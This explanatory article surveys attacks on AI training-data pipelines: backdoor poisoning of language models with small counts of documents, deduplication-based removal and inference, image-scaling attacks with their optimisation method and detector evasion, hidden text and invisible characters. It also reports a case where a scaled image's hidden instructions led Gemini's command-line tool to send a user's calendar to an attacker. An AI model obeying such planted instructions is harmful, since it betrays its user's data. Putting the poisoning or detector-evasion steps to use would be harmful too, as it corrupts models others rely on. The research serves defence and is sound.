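# Attacks on the Preprocessing, Deduplication and Filtering of AI Training Data

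## What happens to data before training, and what could an attacker want from it?

Language models and image models learn from very large collections of text and pictures, mostly taken from the public web. Before training, a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs, extracts the usable text or images from each page, discards most of what it finds, removes copies and converts the rest into a corpus, the collection of documents or image-caption pairs on which a model trains. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists five objectives for this work, including better performance, cheaper training, less bias and toxicity, and trustworthy test results, but resistance to sabotage is not among them.

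Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can supply input to the programs that preprocess, deduplicate and filter training data. Most research on this danger concerns poisoned documents, which an attacker places where a crawler will find them in order to change how a trained model behaves. The goal is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd string of characters. Other attacks aim to get somebody else's work removed from the corpus, or to find out what the corpus contains, rather than to change the model's behaviour.

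### From web page to tokens

A blog post about repairing a bicycle might have a menu across the top, an advertisement at the side and a few reader comments underneath. It enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, stores the page's HTML. For most openly documented corpora, that crawler is run by Common Crawl, a public web archive that held around 250 billion pages by late 2023.

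A main-text extractor then reduces the HTML to plain text. It is meant to keep the post and drop the menu and the advertisement, and it may keep or drop the comments. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that using either of two common extractors, Trafilatura or Resiliparse, instead of Common Crawl's ready-made text raised the resulting models' average benchmark score by at least 2.5 points.

Many pipelines next identify the language of each document, so that the builder can keep text in the languages the model should learn. A small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in English, for example, and the pipeline keeps documents that score at or above a cutoff. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), its English-only predecessor FineWeb used a cutoff of 0.65, and about 40% of all documents reached it.

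Heuristic filters are hand-written rules about surface features of a text, such as its length, its share of symbols and how often it repeats itself. They remove spam, keyword lists and broken pages with little computation, but they can also discard useful text. When the company Reflection tried a standard set of these rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for its own model, the rules removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

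A quality classifier is a small trained model that scores how closely a document resembles text its builders regard as good. The examples of good text form its reference corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open language models, describes one such corpus, which included instructions with answers, conversations with chatbots, and answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Ordinary web text served as the contrast. "Good" therefore meant something close to "reads like a helpful answer", so the bicycle post has a fair chance of scoring well.

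Toxicity filters remove text that a word list or classifier marks as offensive, sexual or hateful, so that the model does not learn to produce it. Some of this filtering happens earlier and more crudely, by web address, as when FineWeb and Olmo 3 use a blocklist to drop pages from adult sites.

If forty other sites have copied the post, deduplication should reduce the forty-one versions to one. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-duplicates, which differ in a header or a few words, builders mostly use MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap by comparing short fingerprints of their word sequences. Removing copies makes a model less likely to memorise passages and leaves more room for varied text. Finally, a tokenizer cuts the text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads. Builders do not always make a new tokenizer. Olmo 3, for example, uses the tokenizer of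 OLMo 2, which derives from one of OpenAI's.

Olmo 3 started from 252.6 billion web documents. Heuristic and language filters left 38.8 billion, and three rounds of deduplication left 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original number. Olmo 3's builders then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score and drew the training mix from them.

The order of the steps varies between pipelines. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) puts language identification before the heuristic filters, and Olmo 3 puts it after most of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes deduplication in the middle of the pipeline, followed by more heuristic filters. Reflection removes exact copies straight after extraction, which cut 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion documents. It then sorts the remaining documents by subject and gives each subject its own filters. The order matters to an attacker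 because each step works only on what the earlier steps have left.

### From image to training pair

Suppose the post also contains a photograph of the bicycle. Web pages often attach a short description to an image, called alt text, mainly for people who cannot see the picture. Image datasets use it as a caption. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes the basic method, which is to download every image in Common Crawl that has alt text, then drop the image and its caption if the caption has fewer than five characters or the image file is smaller than 5 kilobytes.

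*DataComp* (2023) downloaded about 16.8 billion pairs this way and shrank each image until its longer side was at most 512 pixels, which keeps storage and later processing manageable. For safety filtering, classifiers then scored image and caption for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the builders discarded pairs above a threshold. They also removed images that duplicated those in their evaluation sets, since testing a model on images it was trained on gives misleading results.

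Filtering with CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs to measure how well an image and a text match, removes the most data. The CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its caption, and a low score suggests that the caption describes something else. LAION-400M's builders dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports 50 billion pairs before this step for the later LAION-5B, and roughly five billion remained afterward.

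### Four aims

Albalak and colleagues distinguish steps that change the dataset, by keeping, dropping or repeating whole documents, from steps that change the documents themselves. Filters and deduplication mostly belong to the first group, and extraction, resizing and tokenization to the second. An attacker can exploit either kind of step.

An attacker's most obvious aim is inclusion, which means getting harmful data through the pipeline. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed tools that opponents of AI already run for this or a related purpose. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and false text on every request, and website owners can forward crawlers to it. Nepenthes is a tarpit that wastes crawlers' time with an endless maze of generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites running such tools. These documents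 did enter the archive, but the result is modest. Only 14 of them came from the Poison Fountain feed, all three sites belonged to the tools' own developers, and a stored page must still pass every later step before it reaches a training set.

The reverse goal is exclusion, the removal of data that would otherwise have stayed. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that some deduplication schemes delete every copy of a duplicated item instead of keeping one. Under such a scheme, an attacker can remove a document by planting a copy of it.

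Alteration means that a pipeline step itself changes the data's content. This already happens by accident. Reflection wrote its own extractor because, in its experience, open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code. An attacker would cause such a change on purpose, for instance with an image that becomes a different one when the pipeline shrinks it.

In an inference attack, the attacker learns what else is in the corpus. Debenedetti and colleagues again use deduplication. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph is in a training set, and adds an identical copy with a wrong label. If the original is there, a rule that deletes all copies of a duplicate removes both, and the model doesn't learn the wrong label. If the original is absent, the planted copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can then tell the two cases apart fairly well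 with one query to the trained model, because models usually reproduce the labels they were trained on.

What an attacker can do toward these goals depends on their access. *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that the operator of a poisoning tool controls only what a web address serves, while the corpus builder controls crawling and everything after it. The operator therefore publishes content without knowing whether it will reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers a slightly stronger adversary, an ordinary web user who has no access to anyone's training code, data or model but can download the filters that builders have released and test texts on them. This ability helps the attacker a great deal. For example, the Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's quality classifier, so anyone can rewrite a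 document until it scores well before posting it. Attacks by someone who can inspect and run the component in this way are called white-box attacks.

The same attacker would have to test an attack on Reflection's proprietary extractor and in-house classifier using substitutes, probably poor ones. A stronger model ranked a small set of about 100 documents by quality. The public classifier from DataComp-LM ranked them with almost no correlation to that order (0.017), while Reflection's own classifier reached a correlation of 0.878.

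### How little is enough

An attacker's documents must get through a pipeline that discards 96% of its input, and those that do are a small share of a corpus of billions. Early measurements suggest that a small share can be enough. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the data replaced by poison. They tried four attacks, which aimed to make the model produce gibberish on a trigger (denial of service), repeat its private instructions, comply with harmful requests, or change its opinion of products or facts. They then gave the models the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Every attack except the one aimed at harmful requests still had a measurable effect, and denial of service needed only 0.001% poisoned data.

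If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of a corpus, attacks would get harder as corpora grew, since 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of poison needed does grow with the corpus. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 to 260 billion tokens of data, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create the denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

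A hundred poisoned documents failed to implant the backdoor, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A smaller experiment with a different backdoor, which switches the model from English to German, also suggested that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data.

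The two papers' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they could not tell whether an attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned or on the absolute amount. Their poisoning rate of 0.001% amounts to a million tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues contain about 420,000. The comparison is rough, since the documents differed and Zhang and colleagues measured the effects after post-training.

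The change of unit affects who could carry out an attack. Zhang and colleagues defended 0.1% as realistic partly because an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then made up 4.3% of the OLMo training data. In Olmo 3's mix, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04% of the tokens, so even someone who rewrote both completely would fall short of 0.1%. Altering 250 articles would be far less work than that.

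Still, Souly and colleagues' result is narrow. Producing gibberish on command is about the simplest backdoor there is, they did not test whether it survives post-training, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching version. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, bypassing any filter, so 250 is the number that must get through the pipeline. If a share *p* of planted documents gets through, an attacker who needs *n* of them has to plant *n*/*p*. At the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments under web pages, getting 250 through would take about 190,000 attempts.

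An attacker who wants to make a model worse across the board, however, does need to poison a share of the corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poison fraction ε, the poisoned share of its training tokens, increases. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, followed Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

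An attacker can bypass most of the pipeline for some image datasets. LAION-400M and a similar dataset, COYO-700M, consist of image addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that about $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either dataset. The buyer cannot change the captions but can serve any picture under them after the dataset's builders have finished their safety filtering and CLIP scoring. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 of some 400 million images made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

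Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that anyone had done this and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since gained integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original file. But the checks also reject a picture that its rightful owner has only cropped or resized.

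## How can an image turn into a different image when it is resized?

Many image models accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels. Most photographs on the web are larger, so a program has to shrink them first. An image-scaling attack exploits this step. The attacker alters a large picture so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the shrunken version shows something else. For example, a file that shows a sheep at full size can become a picture of a wolf when it is shrunk for training.

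Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*, using this sheep and wolf as an example. It worked on the default scaling methods of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three widely used machine-learning frameworks. The researchers also attacked four commercial image-recognition services without seeing their code. Because only a few sizes and scaling methods are common, they could test every setting they considered likely with 150 pictures. They then made 935 pictures that showed other subjects at full size but a sheep when shrunk. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one a sheep or a goat, and Microsoft's Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

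The attacker does not need to know anything about the model, because the image changes before the model receives it. Xiao and colleagues described poisoning training sets as one possible use of the attack, but they did not test it and had no evidence that anyone had tried it.

### Scaling as matrix multiplication

In a greyscale picture, or in one colour channel of a colour picture, each pixel is a brightness value from 0 to 255. The picture is therefore a matrix *S* with *m* rows and *n* columns. Common image libraries shrink it first in one direction and then in the other, and each pass computes weighted averages of neighbouring pixels. The whole operation is a product of three matrices:

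scale(*S*) = *L* *S* *R*

The matrix *L* combines rows and *R* combines columns. To produce a picture of *m*′ by *n*′ pixels, *L* must be *m*′ × *m* and *R* must be *n* × *n*′. Their entries depend on the scaling method and the two picture sizes, not on what the picture shows, so an attacker who knows the method and the sizes can compute both matrices in advance. Xiao and colleagues also recovered them without reading any code, by shrinking simple test images and measuring the weights in the output.

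Let *T* be the small picture that the attacker wants the model to receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to the large picture that produces it:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖*L*(*S* + Δ)*R* − *T*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

Every pixel of *S* + Δ must also stay between 0 and 255. The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and keeping it small keeps the picture looking like *S*. The second is the largest error at any pixel of the shrunken picture, which Xiao and colleagues allowed to be up to 1% of the brightness range. Standard optimisation software can solve problems of this form, and Xiao and colleagues sped this up by solving for one column or row at a time.

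Shrinking discards information, so a vast number of large pictures shrink to the same small one. The weights in *L* and *R* determine whether any of them still looks like the original picture.

### Why a few pixels decide the result

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the attack to its root cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. A scaling method computes each output pixel from a small window of source pixels. The width of this window is the kernel width, σ. The scaling ratio, β, is the width of the source divided by the width of the result, and it is also the distance from one window to the next. If β is larger than σ, gaps open between the windows, and the pixels in the gaps have no effect on the result. For a square picture, the share *r* of pixels that count is limited by

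*r* ≤ σ² / β²

In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that Quiring and colleagues examined, σ was 1 for nearest-neighbour scaling, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic, regardless of the picture's size. An attacker can therefore reduce *r* just by starting with a larger picture.

When a program shrinks an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, each output pixel stands for a 4 by 4 block of 16 source pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. Bilinear scaling uses at most four pixels per block, two in each direction, unless it includes anti-aliasing, a smoothing step that widens the window to match the scaling ratio. Area averaging gives all 16 equal weight.

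Suppose that a block is uniformly light grey, with a brightness of 200, and the attacker's target needs a dark 40 at that spot.

| Scaling method | Pixels that count | Smallest change that gives 40 | Mean brightness of the block afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 of 16 | 1 pixel from 200 to 40 | 190 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 4 of 16 | 4 pixels from 200 to 40 | 160 |
| Area averaging | 16 of 16 | 16 pixels from 200 to 40 | 40 |

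At a normal viewing distance the eye blends neighbouring pixels, so the last column roughly shows what a person sees. An attack on nearest-neighbour scaling darkens the block by 5%. An attack on area averaging gives the block the target's shade, so a person sees what the model receives. Quiring and colleagues' sample images at a ratio of 4 fit this pattern. The hidden picture was invisible with a kernel width of 1 and showed through with a width of 2, and with a width of 4 the attack had to overwrite every pixel.

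Bilinear scaling uses at most four source pixels for each output pixel, and an attacker can sometimes reduce that number. When the centre of the window falls exactly on a source pixel, the neighbours get zero weight and bilinear scaling behaves like nearest-neighbour. In the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined, this happened at every whole-number ratio, including 4. In OpenCV, it happened at odd ratios. An attacker targeting OpenCV would therefore do better to start with an image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels than one of 896 by 896, because this raises the ratio from 4 to 5 and reduces the share of pixels that affect the output from 1/4 to 1/25.

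Quiring and colleagues showed 36 participants attack images with scaling ratios between 2 and 10 and asked what they could see. With images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture once the ratio exceeded 5. The library Pillow widens its window in proportion to the ratio for every method except nearest-neighbour, and participants always spotted the hidden picture in images made for its bilinear and bicubic methods. Xiao and colleagues also warn that a dark target hidden in a white picture leaves visible dots.

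### Hiding poison in training images

A person who looks through a training set may notice the manipulation in most poisoned images, but scaling can hide it. Quiring and Rieck (2020) combined poisoning with image-scaling attacks in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*. They trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so they first enlarged them to 256 by 256 so that they could be scaled down.

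Their first attack planted a backdoor. They put a black square in the lower left corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class, so that the model would assign any picture with the square to that class. They then used a scaling attack to hide the square, so that it appeared clearly only when the pictures were resized to 32 by 32 pixels. Poisoning 5% of the training pictures gave almost perfect control over the model, and hiding the square did not lower the success rate. However, a close look still revealed odd noise in the corner, and the wrong labels remained visible.

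A clean-label attack avoids wrong labels. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into a number of cat pictures, which keep their correct label. If *Z* is the dog and *X* a cat, each poisoned picture is

*X*′ = 0.3 *Z* + 0.7 *X*

The model learns to connect the dog's features with the label "cat". Normally a careful viewer can make out the faint dog, but the scaling attack keeps it out of the full-size picture. Quiring and Rieck tried this with 50 randomly chosen pairs of classes. The attack succeeded more often as the number of poisoned pictures increased, and using scaling to hide the poisoning reduced its success only slightly. Even close inspection of these pictures revealed nothing, because the change was weak and spread over the whole picture.

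So hiding poison this way has very little downside for the attacker, at least under the favourable conditions of this experiment. The scaling ratio was 8, a whole number, so TensorFlow's bilinear scaling used only one pixel in 64. The backdoor needed about 2,000 poisoned pictures out of 40,000, or 5%, far more than the 0.01% of a web dataset that Carlini and colleagues found could be bought through expired domains. Quiring and Rieck attribute the high number to their simple trigger, which they did not try to optimise.

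They also assumed that the attacker was an insider or outside contractor who knew the scaling method and the model's input size. With an open dataset, a stranger can often find both in the published code, but must allow for everything that happens to the picture before it is resized. Xiao and colleagues note that cropping, blurring or rotating it first can ruin the attack, and training programs often crop pictures to add variety.

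### Detecting manipulated images

Xiao and colleagues proposed two detectors that shrink a suspicious picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. A normal picture comes back blurred but recognisable, while a manipulated one comes back as something else. One detector compares histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. The other compares how far the pixels of each brightness lie from the centre of the picture.

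Neither detector could find Quiring and Rieck's hidden black square, because it changed only a small area and the rest of the picture stayed much the same after resizing. The detectors did better on the clean-label images, where the whole picture changes. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the histogram method caught 94.5% of them and the other method 48.2%. Quiring and Rieck then adjusted the brightness of the hidden picture to match the visible one. Detection rates dropped sharply, and the poisoning worked almost as well as before.

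Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared old and new detectors more thoroughly in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. They attacked seven combinations of image library and scaling method, using ordinary photographs to make 585 successful attack images for each. When a picture shrank, the global attacks changed all of it, while the local attacks made only a small trigger appear, such as a black box covering 225 of the 50,176 pixels.

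Some of the new detectors analyse frequencies, the fine and coarse repeating patterns that make up a picture. The attacker's pixels lie on a regular grid, which produces peaks at predictable places in the frequency spectrum. The "peak spectrum" method measures how strong the spectrum is at those places, and "peak distance" measures how far the strongest nearby peak is from each one. Spatial detectors instead compare pixels directly. The "clean filter" takes the pixels that the scaling method would use, replaces them with values from their surroundings, and checks how much the picture has changed. A patch-based version does this separately for small areas.

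| Detector | Accuracy, global attacks | Accuracy, local attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter (best version) | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Clean filter, by patches (targeted version) | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Histogram (Xiao and colleagues) | 98.9% | 50.4% |

Half of the test images were harmless, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy therefore also overstates how many local attacks the detectors caught. With about 1% false alarms, the best detector's accuracy of 89.8% means it caught roughly 81% of the backdoored images, and the patch method's 76.4% means it caught only about 54%. A rainbow-coloured trigger was harder to find than a black one and reduced the best detector's accuracy to 78.8%.

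*Decamouflage* (2020), a detection framework by Kim and colleagues, included a method that counts frequency peaks anywhere in an image's spectrum and flags the image if it finds more than one. Ordinary pictures can have several peaks, for example if they show the grille of a car, and in the 2023 tests the method did no better than chance.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it more often. Quiring and colleagues cut the peak-spectrum method's accuracy on local attacks from 87% to 65% by weakening the frequencies that reveal the attack, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Adding false peaks defeated the peak-distance method. The researchers expect the spatial methods to resist such changes, since an attacker would have to alter many more pixels. But the most resistant spatial methods don't work against small triggers. An attacker might also evade the patch-based methods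 by spreading a trigger over several patches, though the researchers didn't test this.

False alarms become a problem at the scale of a web dataset. Suppose that 1,000 of 400 million pictures contain a hidden trigger. The best detector would flag about 800 of them, along with about four million harmless pictures. The builder could discard them all, since filters routinely remove much more than 1% of a dataset, but would learn almost nothing from the alarms about whether anyone had attacked it. The expected position of the peaks also depends on the size of the shrunken picture, so the builder of a public dataset would have to repeat the test for every input size that users might choose.

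### Preventing the attack

Prevention is easier than detection, and the simplest way to prevent the attack is to use a scaling method that takes every pixel into account, such as area averaging. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area averaging. Both always produced the desired small picture, but they overwrote so much of the large one that the hidden picture became visible in every case, even when the attacker could pick a large picture that already resembled the target. However, area averaging is slower than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur detail. Traces of a failed attack can also still make the model misjudge the picture, although not in the way the attacker wanted.

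If a program must keep a vulnerable resizing method, pixel reconstruction can protect it. Quiring and colleagues' filter finds the pixels the method will use and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels, excluding any others the method will use. The filter stopped every standard attack and restored the model's correct output in at least 99.6% of cases. On untouched pictures, the model's output stayed the same about 99% of the time. To get past the filter, an attacker had to change around 40% of the pixels near each affected point, and changing 20% already left obvious marks. The filter took far less time to run than the image model.

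A builder can also inspect pictures after scaling instead of before, as *DataComp*'s builders did. The shrunken version shows a person or a safety classifier what the attacker tried to hide. Inspecting after scaling can also help a filter that compares pictures with captions, although poisoned images can get past such a filter in other ways.

However, the inspection must cover the final size, and many pictures are shrunk twice. The dataset tool saves a smaller copy, and the training program later reduces that copy to the model's input size. An attack aimed at the second reduction would pass an inspection of the saved copy. At least with DataComp's sizes, such an attack would be hard to hide, because reducing 512 pixels to 224 is a ratio of only 2.3, far below the ratio at which most people stopped noticing the hidden picture. Starting from a larger picture would not help the attacker much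 if the first reduction uses area averaging, which blends the altered pixels with their neighbours.

Fingerprint checks on downloaded files don't help here, because a scaling attack can be in the file from the start.

### What current software does by default

Much of the protection now depends on default settings. The tool img2dataset downloads and resizes pictures for large web datasets, and its documentation points to example commands for LAION-400M, LAION-5B, COYO-700M and DataComp's collections. The tool shrinks pictures by area averaging unless the user chooses another method, according to its page on PyPI, the main public directory of Python software. Anyone who builds one of these datasets with that default is using the most robust of the common methods.

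Training frameworks differ more. PyTorch's *Resize* documentation lists bilinear scaling with anti-aliasing as the default. Before version 0.17, PyTorch's image library, torchvision, did not by default apply anti-aliasing to images already converted to tensors, the number arrays that models work with, but it always applied it to images in Pillow's own format. NVIDIA's *Interpolation methods*, a guide to its data-loading library DALI, lists anti-aliasing as now the default for linear scaling too.

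TensorFlow, by contrast, uses bilinear scaling without anti-aliasing by default, according to its documentation for version 2.1. A later TensorFlow page confirms that the window widens only if the user turns anti-aliasing on. The machine-learning library Keras 3 has the same default in its interface for the programming language R, according to R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*. These anti-aliasing settings do not protect a program that uses nearest-neighbour scaling, which still copies single pixels.

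Products that shrink images before passing them to a trained model can have the same flaw. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images containing hidden written instructions that became readable only after Google's Gemini tools, Google Assistant and other products shrank the images. In one demonstration, such an image made Gemini's command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker.

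## How can a page give the training corpus text that its readers never see?

In an image-scaling attack, a person sees one version of a picture and the model receives another. Text on a web page can differ in the same way. A server sends the page as an HTML file, which holds the words along with instructions for displaying them. To render the page, a reader's browser applies style sheets that set the size, colour and position of each element, runs scripts that can add or remove content, and draws the characters in a font. A main-text extractor typically works on the HTML file and skips most of these steps, so it can add text to the corpus that no reader saw and miss some that every reader did.

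### Crawlers with and without a browser

Common Crawl saves the HTML file as the server sent it, without running any scripts. Other crawlers load each page in a headless browser, which has no visible window, and save the page after its scripts have run.

Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts doesn't work as a way to plant text in a training corpus, even though anyone can buy space through an advertising network, whose software places the advert on many sites without each owner's approval. They examined about 1.06 million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Almost 93% were empty containers, which a script would fill only when a browser opened the page. Nearly all the others were impossible to classify, 0.15% were image banners, and none contained a text advert.

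Graf and colleagues then revisited 10,000 of the pages with a headless browser that waited for the adverts to load. Most slots now filled, but 76% held an iframe from another site. An iframe is a separate document embedded in the page, and browsers stop the page from reading one that comes from another site. Another 5.6% of the slots put text into the page itself, but advertisers wrote none of this text, which consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code. These findings cover only adverts that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles or banners that a site's owner inserts.

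Comments are a better route for an attacker because the server usually includes them in the HTML. Graf and colleagues posted test comments on a local WordPress site and got the same text with and without a browser. In simulated attacks on real pages, the extractor Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

A tool built to feed text to crawlers can also fail if it relies on scripts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* checked eight public addresses that served generated text for crawlers. One used a script to assemble its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without that text.

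### What three extractors keep

Suppose the bicycle blog has a small page with a title, a paragraph about a slipping chain and a plain list of links to other posts. The table shows what Trafilatura, Resiliparse and full-page extraction would probably return for this page, judging by how they behaved in the tests for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Full-page extraction keeps all the text on a page without looking for the main content.

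| Extractor | Page as described | Same page without the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | The paragraph | Nothing |
| Resiliparse | The paragraph, and perhaps some link text | Link text |
| Full-page extraction | Title, paragraph and link text | Title and link text |

Iocaine, a crawler trap, generates large numbers of pages like the one in the last column, with a title, some metadata and links to more such pages, but no article. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages, so a pipeline modelled on FineWeb's dropped those pages at the first step. Resiliparse kept a median of 1,050 characters per page, and full-page extraction kept 1,277. Later filters removed every Iocaine page from the Resiliparse pipeline, but 3.8% remained in the full-page pipeline, which was modelled on that of C4, an older web corpus. This filtering does little harm to Iocaine's operators,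 since the trap is mainly meant to waste crawlers' time.

The choice of extractor made little difference to pages from Nepenthes, the trap that produces whole paragraphs of plausible nonsense. For one set of these pages, the three extractors kept medians of 664, 708 and 834 characters, so later filters had to remove the text. An attacker therefore only has to put text in paragraphs to get it past extraction.

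Links can still make such a page less likely to survive when a pipeline extracts the full page. The researchers rebuilt another trap's page format and raised the number of links per page from 5 to 60. Survival in the C4 pipeline fell from 49.2% to 28.6% because the link text stayed in the document. Survival in the FineWeb pipeline remained at 91.9% because Trafilatura discarded the list of links as navigation.

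Extracting the text from a page's HTML can also make nonsense easier to detect. Tags are highly predictable, so a page that still contains them gets a low perplexity score, and a perplexity filter treats it as ordinary writing. Such a filter passed 68.1% of the Nepenthes pages generated from old books when the tags were left in, but only 1.2% when they were removed. The published pipelines in the study do not use a perplexity filter, so they do not get this benefit.

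### Hidden text and invisible characters

A page's style rules can hide text from readers while leaving it in the HTML. They can shrink the text to almost nothing, move it off the screen or stop the browser from displaying it. Ordinary sites also hide text, for example in menus that open on a click. An attacker could use the same rules to add a paragraph to a page without its visitors noticing.

Whether hidden text reaches the corpus depends on the extractor. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *ExpShield* that parsing tools such as Beautiful Soup strip the markup but keep text that the style rules hide. An extractor could check the HTML for hiding instructions, but a site can keep them in a separate style sheet, which the extractor would have to fetch and apply.

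Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, which marks a place where a line may break. Invisible characters leave the visible wording exactly as it was, whereas lookalike letters, which can confuse classifiers, replace visible characters.

Most published cleaning pipelines do not remove invisible characters. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, collected 130 characters that were invisible in their tests and ran samples containing them through reconstructions of six pipelines, including those of C4, Dolma and FineWeb. The Pile's pipeline removed seven of the characters, and the other five removed none. The characters also survived posting on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn, although Reddit and LinkedIn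 wrote many of them as codes in the page source. Far fewer survived in PDF files, where the researchers recovered 20 of the 130 with one font and only two with another.

Li and colleagues wanted to give authors a way to prove that somebody had fine-tuned a model on their work. They hid a sequence of invisible characters in a set of documents, fine-tuned a model on those documents, and gave it a prompt containing the first part of the sequence. If the model produced the rest, it had probably trained on the marked documents. The method detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had trained on them, with no false alarms. Forty marked documents, 4% of the training data, were enough for models to reproduce the sequence regularly.

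Technically, this resembles a backdoor with an invisible trigger. It is quite different from an attack on pretraining, where 40 documents would be a far smaller share of the data. Paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, also removed every mark.

### ExpShield

ExpShield, by Liu and colleagues, uses hidden text and invisible characters to protect authors. It alters a text before publication so that a model trained on it without permission will not memorise the original wording, while human readers see no change.

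ExpShield is based on the idea that a model memorises a passage mainly through its hard-to-predict words. It uses a small language model to find these words. One version inserts random words before them and hides the insertions with page styling. Another splits the hard-to-predict words with invisible characters. In the GPT-2 tokenizer, for example, a single zero-width space turns "language" from one token into four, so the model learns a string of fragments instead of the word.

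Liu and colleagues tested the protection with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. They measured the attacker's success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To make the test hard, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 that they had modified to leak more about its training data. Without protection, the strongest of four attacks reached an AUC of 0.95 on medical texts. Invisible characters reduced this to 0.55.

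That reduction required inserting up to as many tokens as the text itself contained. With 40% as many, the AUC was 0.59 for invisible characters and 0.77 for random words placed before the hard ones. Results varied between models and kinds of text, with no clear trend by model size. The full amount reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 1.00 to 0.52 for BLIP-2, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that describes images.

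The experiments trained models directly on the altered texts, so these results assume that the insertions survive crawling and cleaning. Liu and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Parsers such as Beautiful Soup keep hidden text. Deduplication would not remove ExpShield's insertions, because they do not repeat. Quality filters judge whole documents or sentences, so they might drop the entire page, but that would also protect the author.

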